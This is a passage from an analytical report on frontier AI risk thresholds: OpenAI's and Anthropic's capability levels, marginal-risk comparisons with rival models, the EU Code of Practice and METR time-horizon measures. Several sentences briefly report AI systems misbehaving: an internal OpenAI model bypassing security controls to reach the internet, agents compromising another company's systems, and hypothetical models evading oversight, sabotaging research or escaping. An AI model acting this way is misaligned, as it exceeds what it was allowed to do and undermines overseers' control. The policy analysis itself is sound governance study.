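The table can't show whether AI advanced faster in cybersecurity than in biology, because OpenAI describes the levels separately for each category and they rank capabilities only within that category. Cybersecurity went from High to possibly Critical in about six months while biology stayed at High, but the distance between those two levels may be much larger in biology.

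### What a shared label hides

Several generations of models can have the same label even though their abilities differ. OpenAI says it strengthened its cybersecurity safeguards with each launch after February 2026, yet the label stayed at High until Astra. The company was responding to changes in its models, or in the threats they faced, that did not affect the label.

In biology, too, the "High" level doesn't show where Astra improved and where it declined. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation, tested versions of Astra before its release. When asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, a version without the usual refusals reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On one test of biological knowledge, Astra got the highest score SecureBio had seen, but on another it scored 62%, below its predecessor's 68%.

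OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had two lower levels, Low and Medium, which the company dropped in April 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, argues that these levels helped people compare models on a scale from no danger to Critical, and that without them o3 has the same label as a model that can barely write a sentence. He concedes that they had little practical effect, because everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium-risk models and any decent model would be at least Medium by April 2025.

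Google DeepMind made the opposite change in April 2026 by adding its tracked levels, which cover significant risks that could appear before a model reaches a critical level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review on Substack, welcomes the addition but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI's scale saturates at Critical, its highest level, so models that follow Astra can become far better at cyberattacks without any change in their label. The tests can also saturate. OpenAI has retired the two tests it used for High in cybersecurity and is considering retiring two of the four biology tests.

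### When a company cannot rule a level out

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It based this conclusion on a few days of preliminary tests, along with expert assessments. This is a weaker claim than saying that Astra had reached the Critical level.

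Suppose a test estimates a model's ability at s, with a margin of error of u on either side, and the danger starts at c. A company that waits for proof acts when the whole range is above the threshold:

s − u ≥ c

A company that acts when it can't rule the danger out needs only the top of the range to reach it:

s + u ≥ c

Let c be 80 and u be 15, and suppose successive models score 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100. The precautionary company acts at the model that scores 70, because that model's ability could be as high as 85. The company that waits for proof acts only at the model that scores 100, three generations later.

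The precautionary rule also depends on how good the tests are. If the margin grows to 25 points, the company starts safeguards with the model that scores 60, and if the margin shrinks to 5, it starts with the one that scores 80. The danger starts at the same point, but the score that triggers safeguards falls as uncertainty grows. Saturated tests increase uncertainty, because a test that all strong models pass can't show how far any of them is from a higher level. A model can therefore move to a higher class because the tests have become less informative.

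Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) made explicit that the company would treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that ruling out a threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, a news summary, reports that the company had found its capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected.

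One of Google DeepMind's capability levels depends partly on the company's own uncertainty. A model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. A better experiment could allow the company to rule this out, and the same model would then no longer meet the definition.

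Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches them. If a model sets off an alert but experts judge it to be still far from the critical level, the company may raise the alert threshold. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 80, the alert threshold is 60 and a model scores 62. Raising the threshold to 70 is sensible if the test turned out to be easier than the dangerous task, but it halves the safety margin from 20 points to 10. The company may also lower the threshold if faster progress makes the margin too small.

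A precautionary rule makes good sense as a trigger for safeguards, because they take time to build and a late response could be disastrous. After the August 7 statement, OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the cost of its monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. (The company's two-week pause in some training followed a separate incident, in which its agents compromised another company's systems, so it doesn't measure the effect of the Critical label.)

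The same statement is easy to misread when used as evidence of progress. OpenAI changed its conclusion about a model on August 7, but on a chart of the company's labels, the model itself appears to jump from High to Critical that day. More evidence supported the higher label in September, so the precaution looks justified in this case. In biology, OpenAI still describes the High level as precautionary. A researcher who dates AI's progress by these labels would treat a confirmed finding and an unresolved doubt as the same kind of event.

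What a company must do when a model reaches a level can also be less fixed than the level itself. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework did not specify those safeguards, so OpenAI had to work out the details in the weeks after Astra's first results, while letting work that met the new controls continue. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework to cover training and deployment more fully and to better reflect what future models can do.

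### Levels rewritten as models approached them

Companies often rewrite their capability levels as models get closer to them, partly because they know more by then about what the models can do and which abilities are dangerous. But a strict definition also becomes burdensome for the company at that point, so outsiders have reason to look closely at the changes.

OpenAI removed its two lower levels in April 2025, two months before it reported that its models were approaching High in biology. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the rewrite as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with clearer guidance on how the company assesses them. The new version also dropped persuasion as a category because OpenAI judged that it did not fit its criteria for severe harm. Mowshowitz found this reasoning unconvincing and argued that the need for society to respond doesn't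 excuse OpenAI from acting too. A model can now become much more persuasive without any change in its classifications.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High directly calls for safeguards against a model that acts against its developers' intentions, so if its threshold is too high, those safeguards will come late as well.

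Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024. The third, from September 2025, sharpened the definitions of its capability levels to identify the threats that needed the strictest treatment (Google DeepMind, 2025). Narrower definitions can leave out lesser but still serious dangers, which the tracked levels introduced in April 2026 partly cover.

Anthropic's first policy linked each level to safeguards and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own. Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that these abilities, at the level it had first described, did not justify the stronger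 safeguards.

The higher threshold for biological weapons has changed more than once. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes with expert teams by designing new weapons, greatly speeding up existing work or removing technical barriers. The current threshold concerns a well-funded team that could do without rare specialists, and weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. It also includes the 2023 baseline, which the 2025 wording lacked. Not all of these differences date from the revision of May 26, 2026, because a general rewrite in February 2026 came between the two versions.

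The 2025 and current definitions cover different dangers, so it is hard to say which is stricter, and the change of wording alone could raise or lower a model's class. A model that halves the time a state programme needs but can't replace any of its leading specialists would probably have met the 2025 definition, but it might not meet the current one. The current wording more clearly covers a model that can replace a specialist whom a private group could never recruit, even if that model adds little to a state programme that already employs several.

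Anthropic said it made the May revision "to better track the threat model of concern", meaning the particular way it expects the harm to come about. That is a legitimate reason to change a definition, but it could equally justify making the threshold easier or harder to reach. Readers could tell which the revision did if the company classified the same models under both wordings, just as researchers compare an old and a new rater by having both score the same cases. The May changelog entry doesn't include such a comparison.

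## What happens when a model's risk is judged against rival models?

A model that would be unacceptably dangerous on its own can look acceptable beside rivals that are just as dangerous, because the comparison counts only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other available systems already pose. Suppose a certain kind of attack has a 1% chance of succeeding somewhere in a year without AI, a 5% chance with the models already on sale, and a 5.5% chance once a new model joins them. The new model adds half a percentage point to the existing risk, but it might add four if it were the only model in the world. It would probably add even less if its developer released it six months later, because rivals keep improving, whereas a baseline fixed in 2021 stays the same.

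### From open weights to rival products

The term "marginal risk" became prominent in the debate over open-weight models. Opponents of publishing weights cited studies in which these models gave dangerous help, for example with pathogens. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that such a study proves little without a comparison to what the same people could do with a search engine or a closed model. They asked researchers to describe the existing risk and defences first, and then to show how much risk an open model adds and how hard that added risk is to defend against. They found most of the research inadequate by this test, but they did find considerable added risk from open image models used to make fake intimate pictures of other people.

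Used this way, marginal risk is a standard of evidence that keeps people from blaming a model for harm that would have happened anyway. Companies now also use it to decide whether to release a model or how strongly to protect it. The existing technology they compare it with includes models competitors released a few weeks earlier.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". This standard was absolute because it didn't refer to what other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that commitment with two lists. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The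 second covers what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, which it doesn't promise to do alone.

The lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. The industry list calls for security that would probably have to meet Security Level 4, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against state-level attackers. Anthropic's own plan is to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of critical development work and have AI search those records for threats.

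Anthropic mainly argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do together. If one company pauses to build safeguards while the others carry on, the least careful developers determine the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also gave practical reasons: RAND considers the next standard up, Security Level 5, "currently not possible", and the American government had moved slowly on AI safety. The company could have kept its old promise by defining the future safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it rejected this because that would go against the policy's purpose.

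The old promise was less absolute than it looked because it had an escape clause. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace the clause through the earlier versions in GovAI's assessment of the change. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

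Version 3 therefore mainly changed the default. Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. It now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals are careful or far behind. The difference matters most when a company can't tell how careful its rivals are. The old rule would have required it to keep the strong safeguards until it knew more, but the new one doesn't require it to adopt them.

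### Three commitments that depend on competitors

On December 2, Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4, from July 2026, as current. An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour determines the company's duties.

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will very soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed while the lead lasts |
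| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of that kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

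A model is "highly capable" if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The day before, Anthropic had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic already counts any particular model as highly capable.

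Even if it does, the first commitment requires a clear lead. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company in such a race will seldom have clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up.

A single competitor can keep the second commitment from applying. Suppose five rivals are about to have highly capable models, and four can show that theirs are safe. If the fifth is careless, or just secretive, Anthropic lacks the evidence about "all competitors" that the commitment requires. Then neither promise to delay applies, and the third commitment requires only an effort. This gap is deliberate, because Anthropic thinks pausing alone could do harm in a close race with a careless rival, which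 may also be the most likely case.

Anthropic can still pause in other circumstances and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so. The company's leaders at the time would decide, since this wording doesn't bind them as a promise would.

### Reporting a high absolute risk

The policy requires Anthropic's regular risk reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, so a comparison with rivals isn't enough. The company must also acknowledge when it considers this risk significant, even if its models add little to the total.

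If Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish more of its reasoning. The report must compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how much the comparison affected the decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

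Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. When marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it. The trust appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. But people inside the company decide whether the role was major, and no level of absolute risk automatically stops a release. If the chance of a disaster rose from 5% to 20% across the industry, Anthropic would have to disclose its view of the increase, but it could still release the model if the board and the trust accepted that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk was small.

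### OpenAI's clause and the EU's safer comparison

OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust the safeguards it requires in a field if another developer releases a system that reaches OpenAI's High or Critical level in that field without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

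The last condition sets a floor, but the floor may be very low. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 90% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 30%, and they would still be stronger than the rival's. Most of the protection therefore comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself assesses.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary route to complying with the AI Act, uses comparison much more narrowly. A company can skip the independent outside evaluation of a new model if the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must normally have passed the full risk assessment, although models released before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also qualify. The company must know the reference model well, which in practice favours the company's own models.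 The new model must not score more than negligibly higher on relevant capability tests, and the company must not know of any other difference that would make it riskier.

The Code compares the new model with one already found to pose acceptable risk, so a rival can't loosen the rule by releasing a dangerous model. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, applies when a rival has released a model without adequate protection. The Code's exception for older models is a weak point because some of them never had the full assessment.

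### Ten small steps

Suppose regulators or companies adopt a rule that a release passes if its risk is no more than 10% above that of the riskiest model available. The riskiest model at the start has a risk score of 100, and every developer uses the full allowance.

| Release | Risk of the new model | Increase over the riskiest earlier model | Increase over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
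| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 5 | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | 159% |

If the risk starts at 100 and each release raises it by 10%, it reaches 100 × 1.1^n after n releases. Ten releases therefore multiply it by about 2.6, even though each one passes. If five companies make two of these releases each, no company decides to more than double the risk. A stricter allowance slows the rise but doesn't stop it. The risk doubles by the eighth release with a 10% allowance and by the fifteenth with a 5% allowance.

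Developers won't always take as much risk as the rule allows, and some releases will be safer than earlier models. But a safer release doesn't lower the limit on risk, because the limit depends on the riskiest model available. It falls only if somebody withdraws that model or improves its safeguards, and nobody can withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

If regulators keep comparing new models with the first one, the second release fails, since 121 is more than 10% above 100. They could instead keep the moving comparison and add an absolute ceiling of 150, so that the first four releases pass and the fifth fails.

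Steps of 10% are also much too small for current tests to measure. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work, but the results were ambiguous. Anthropic noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A comparison with rivals adds a second uncertain estimate, usually of a model whose developer shares less information. If each estimate could be wrong by half, a company could sincerely report an increase of 10% when the real increase was 50%.

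Judging models by their marginal risk can miss a danger even when no model is riskier than the last. Suppose five companies sell equally capable models, any one of which is enough to raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1% to 5%. Each company can correctly calculate that withdrawing its own model would change nothing, even though the five models together add four percentage points.

### Why a lone pause may not help

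The defence of marginal risk starts from the sound principle that a decision should depend on what it changes. If one of those five companies withdraws its model, the chance of an attack stays at 5%, and its customers lose a useful product. If the company's research had been lowering the risk from all models by 0.2 percentage points, and that research ended with the withdrawal, the risk would rise to 5.2%. A rule that forced the company to withdraw because 5% is unacceptable would then increase the risk.

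Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, justifies Anthropic's existence in a similar way, arguing that a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would otherwise be. Careful practices attract staff, and competitors then copy those practices to avoid losing candidates. Amodei thinks this influence is strongest when the company leads, but admits that leading also speeds up the whole field. A marginal calculation that treats rivals' progress as given can easily omit this speedup.

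An absolute rule doesn't deal well with cases where enforcing it raises the risk. A company can reasonably refuse to do something dangerous even if others will do it anyway, just as many people would refuse to sell a weapon to a murderer who could buy it next door. But that is an argument about responsibility, and it doesn't make anyone safer. People who care mainly about preventing disasters need to know how often the defence's factual claim is true.

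### When rivals' weights are public, and when they are not

The claim that a model adds little risk when its rivals are equally capable is most plausible for misuse, and when one of those rivals has public weights. An attacker can remove that rival's safeguards and run it in private, so a closed model with good safeguards adds almost no risk. If all the rivals are closed, an attacker has to get past some model's safeguards, and each additional model gives them another chance to succeed.

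The table shows the chance that a determined attacker gets dangerous help from at least one model. This assumes the attacker tries every model, all the models are equally useful, and success with one is independent of success with another. The company's safeguards fail 10% of the time unless the company copies its weakest rival.

| Models already available | Without the company's model | With its model | If it copies the weakest rival's safeguards |
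|---|---|---|---|
| One with public weights and no working safeguards | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four closed models whose safeguards each fail 10% of the time | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Three closed models that fail 10% of the time and one that fails 60% | 71% | 74% | 88% |

With four careful rivals, the chance without the company is 1 − 0.9^4, or 34%, and a fifth careful model raises it by 7 percentage points. If one of the four rivals is careless, another careful model adds only 3 points, so the defence of continuing is fairly strong. Weakening safeguards is much harder to defend, because copying the careless rival raises the chance from 74% to 88%. In practice, a trick that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's, which would make all these increases smaller.

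Even when a rival model's weights are public, a new release can add risk, because attackers still need the hardware to run the open model. If open models trail the best closed ones by six months, attackers can get from them only the abilities closed models had six months ago, not the new ones that make a release worrying.

Loss of control is different again, because a rival's published model doesn't replace the risk that a company's own AI systems will sabotage its research or escape from its computers. If five companies each face an independent 1% chance of such an event in a year, the chance that at least one suffers it is 4.9%. If one of them stops, the chance falls to 3.9%, so that company was adding nearly a full percentage point even though the other four carry the same risk. The defence has to rely entirely on the indirect benefits of staying in the race, which are harder to measure.

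The time gained from a delay also depends on the company's lead. If the leader delays and its nearest rival is three months behind, society gets up to three more months to prepare, while a delay by a company in fourth place adds almost no time. Anthropic's first competitor commitment fits this reasoning, since it requires caution when the company leads and drops that requirement when the lead is gone.

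### Would the others follow?

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as comparison with "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Much of the argument depends on the word "unavoidably". Rivals' risks are unavoidable only if nothing Anthropic does will change how they behave, but the company was founded on the idea that its example influences other developers.

Suppose that pausing alone would raise the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points, while a pause that the other companies joined would lower it by 2 points. If p is the chance that they follow, pausing reduces the expected risk when

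2 × p > 0.2 × (1 − p)

which is true if p is more than 1/11, or about 9%. The figures are invented, and a smaller benefit from a joint pause would raise the required chance. Still, a company can't settle the matter by showing that a lone pause would fail. It also has to estimate how likely its pause is to remain a lone one.

Anthropic did something close to the experiment in November 2026, when it postponed the main training run of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Constantin reports that it also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and began waiting 14 days before using a frontier-advancing model in research on future ones. No incident had forced the delay. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026),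 so investors, at least, didn't treat a six-week delay as seriously damaging.

OpenAI had delayed training of its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed security controls to reach the internet. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledged that slowing down weakens their competitive position. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass people.

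These delays show that a leading company can slow down on its own for weeks and remain competitive. They provide much less evidence about a year-long pause. They also don't establish that one company's restraint produces another's, because OpenAI acted first and for its own reasons. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants a law that would slow all the companies down.

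### GovAI's assessment and the critics

Williams and Freund, in GovAI's assessment, disliked Anthropic's change at first but came to view it more favourably. They think the collective action problem is real, and they already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. In their view, the company could keep its promise and fall behind, keep the promise but use the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last option, partly because the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't.

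A company that wants to release a model still has an incentive to estimate the model's marginal risk as low, although under the new policy it must also publish its view of the absolute risk. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but note that they rely largely on the company's own account, and that outside review is required only under narrow conditions. They also doubt that reporting an unacceptable risk would have the same effect as a pause, which would have been a credible warning because of what the company would have given up.

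Their other main worry is about imitation. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some may now weaken their promises without adding comparable reports. If they do, the baseline for everyone's marginal risk gets worse. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for every model above a certain capability. By its own logic, they add, it should also push harder for regulation. (They wrote this in March 2026, before Amodei published proposals for federal legislation.)

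Other critics are harsher. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *what if anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* considers the company's statement that it can't pause alone close to "lip service". The six-week delay in November is some evidence against that charge, though it is far from the pause the critics have in mind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold and costly decisions but holds that a developer can be the best available and still fall short of what the situation requires. Comparing a developer with its rivals can support the claim that it is the best available, but can't show whether it does enough.

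Companies could also try to pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer should pause and notify the others, who would also pause related work. They would all resume only after meeting set safety thresholds. A summary from Fudan University describes a similar, more recent proposal in which well-funded developers in several countries would stop under the same conditions, with checks that each had stopped. A careless rival would no longer be a fixed part of the baseline if it joined such an agreement.

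## Can thresholds be tied to human ability or to the pace of progress?

Human ability seems a steadier reference than rival models because people don't improve much in a few months. But it is steady only if the people work without AI, and it can't distinguish between models that outperform everyone. A threshold for the pace of progress has no such ceiling, but it needs a baseline pace. In November 2026, observers disagreed about whether Anthropic had doubled its own pace, partly because they used different baselines.

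### Percentiles of skilled adults

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Levels of AGI* (2023), proposed levels of AI performance that refer to people:

| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
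| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI" rates narrow skills and general ability separately. It places ChatGPT at Emerging for general ability and the chess program Stockfish at Superhuman for chess. It compares systems with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English writing is judged against that of fluent, literate adults.

These percentiles are measured among skilled adults, not AI models, so any number of models can pass the 90th percentile, and one company's progress doesn't change the levels of other companies' models. The median occupation is different because each occupation helps set the median used to classify it.

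The steps between levels are uneven. Suppose human skill follows a bell curve and a model improves by one standard deviation a year. The model takes about 15 months to get from Competent to Expert and 13 more to reach Virtuoso. Beating everyone then takes another 11 months if there are a thousand skilled adults, but 30 months if there are a million, because the best of a million people is further above average. The scale doesn't distinguish between systems beyond that point. A chess program that narrowly beats the world champion and another that beats that program every time are both Superhuman.

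The levels also shift if the adults start using AI. Suppose the 90th-percentile adult scores 80 on a test and a model scores 82, which makes it Expert. If the adults can then use the model, any of them can score 82 by handing in its answers, and those who improve on the answers score more. The same model on its own would then rank near the bottom, below the Competent level. A rule that tied safeguards to the Expert level would remove them just as the model came into wide use. Comparing the model with people who have only the tools of a named year avoids this problem, which is why OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biology is useful.

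But it is getting harder to find people who will work without AI. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, ran into this in a study of how much AI speeds up software developers. The study systematically missed the tasks on which developers expected AI to help most, and probably the keenest users of AI too. METR concluded that its estimate of the speed-up was likely to be too low. (It had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which can't have helped.)

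### How long a task takes a person

METR's best-known measure is based on how long tasks take humans, not on how models rank against humans. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon isn't how long the model can work alone. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

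METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person t hours and the model's horizon is h hours, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that horizons at 80% reliability were roughly five times shorter than at 50%. That corresponds to a b of about 0.86. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then succeed on 80% of tasks that take people about three hours, and on 20% of those that take 80 hours.

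A threshold of, say, 40 hours would be absolute as long as METR kept using its recorded human times. If METR instead timed people again every year as they worked with the latest AI tools, the threshold would move. The 2025 paper found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If people with AI also got twice as fast every year, a horizon measured in their time would double only about every 17 months, even if the models kept improving at the same rate.

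The professionals start each task without prior context, as a new hire would, so someone who knows the project might need far less time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results.

### What happens past the longest tasks

By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Measuring a 50% time horizon requires tasks that the model fails about half the time, and METR was running out of such tasks for strong models. Nobody could have said with much confidence which models had reached a threshold of 40 hours, even though the threshold itself would have been well defined.

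Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues gave METR's response in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones, for which it estimated how long a human would take. The exponential growth continued for some abilities, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

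A single time horizon therefore can't represent human-level ability in general. It suits a threshold for hacking fairly well, because a program can check whether an attack worked, but it is a worse guide to whether AI can choose a promising research direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If those ratios are right, a model with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours could handle about one hour of OpenAI's own research work at that reliability.

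The same multiple of human time can add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that equal multiples were equal steps in difficulty. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from models moving quickly through the range where difficulty hardly rises.

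The length of a horizon is also much less certain than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. An error as large as the typical difference between two people moves every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 16-hour horizon could then be anything from 7 to 37 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's average leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Yet the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version. (The exception might be if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.)

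An error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizon is 1.2 doublings. At seven months per doubling, the estimated date on which models pass a given horizon could therefore be more than eight months too early or too late. This favours thresholds based on the pace of progress, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

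The current version of Anthropic's safety policy, from July 2026, contains a threshold for pace. It concerns AI that automates AI research, and there are two ways to reach it. The company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires all of the following:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect without significant AI help.
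- That is also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automated research, and not just more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much training compute and algorithms that are three times as efficient, together worth a 9-fold increase in compute. Doubling that rate would give an 81-fold increase in one year (9 × 9), not 18-fold (9 × 2).

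That is a demanding standard for the research itself. If compute still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, the researchers must fit three normal years of algorithmic progress into one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, allows for some uncertainty and assumes that algorithms must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If their labour and that compute matter equally,

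rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, making discoveries two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner, though this is a rough guess. A company can therefore truthfully report that AI has more than doubled its researchers' output while still being well below the threshold. In July, METR (2026) found this combination plausible at Anthropic.

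METR (2026) explained why a pace condition is worth having in its review of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that its models couldn't automate research and so posed very little risk of this kind. METR agreed that the risk was very low but objected that research could speed up substantially long before AI fully automated it. A threshold that required AI to replace the staff entirely would miss that earlier speedup.

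As with the novices in a laboratory, comparing each year with the last could miss a steady build-up. Progress that got 50% faster every year would never double in a single year, but after two years it would be 2.25 times as fast as at the start. Anthropic's historical baseline resembles a fixed date, because the period before AI contributed much to research is over and can't produce new data. Requiring three generations also prevents one unusually large gain from setting the threshold too high. If five equally spaced generations gained 5, 5, 12, 5 and 5 points, the best run of three would average about 7.3. Doubling that average gives a threshold of about 15 points per generation, instead of the 24 from doubling the largest single gain.

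### Why offsetting a slowdown doesn't count

Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since its February rewrite. It described the April change as partly substantive but meant to better reflect the original intention. In July, Anthropic decided that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

The table shows the effect with invented rates, in points of capability per year.

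| Situation | Fastest past rate | Rate expected now without AI | Actual rate | Threshold met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI offsets a slowdown | 15 | 7 | 15 | No |
| AI doubles a steady rate | 15 | 15 | 30 | Yes |
| Extra compute does much of the work | 15 | 25 | 35 | No |

In the first case, AI more than doubles what the company would achieve without it, but the overall rate of progress is no higher than before. Anthropic reasons that if other factors keep slowing progress as much as AI speeds it up, the trend may continue. The threshold is meant to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI ever faster, and Anthropic admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

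The decision makes sense for that danger but leaves a gap for others, because AI that does much of a company's research has many chances to sabotage it whether or not overall progress speeds up. Anthropic covers that risk with a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. The first row also shows that whether a company crosses a pace threshold depends as much on its circumstances as on its models. The same model could put one company over the threshold and leave another, with slower growth in compute, well short of it.

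### The scale that measures the pace

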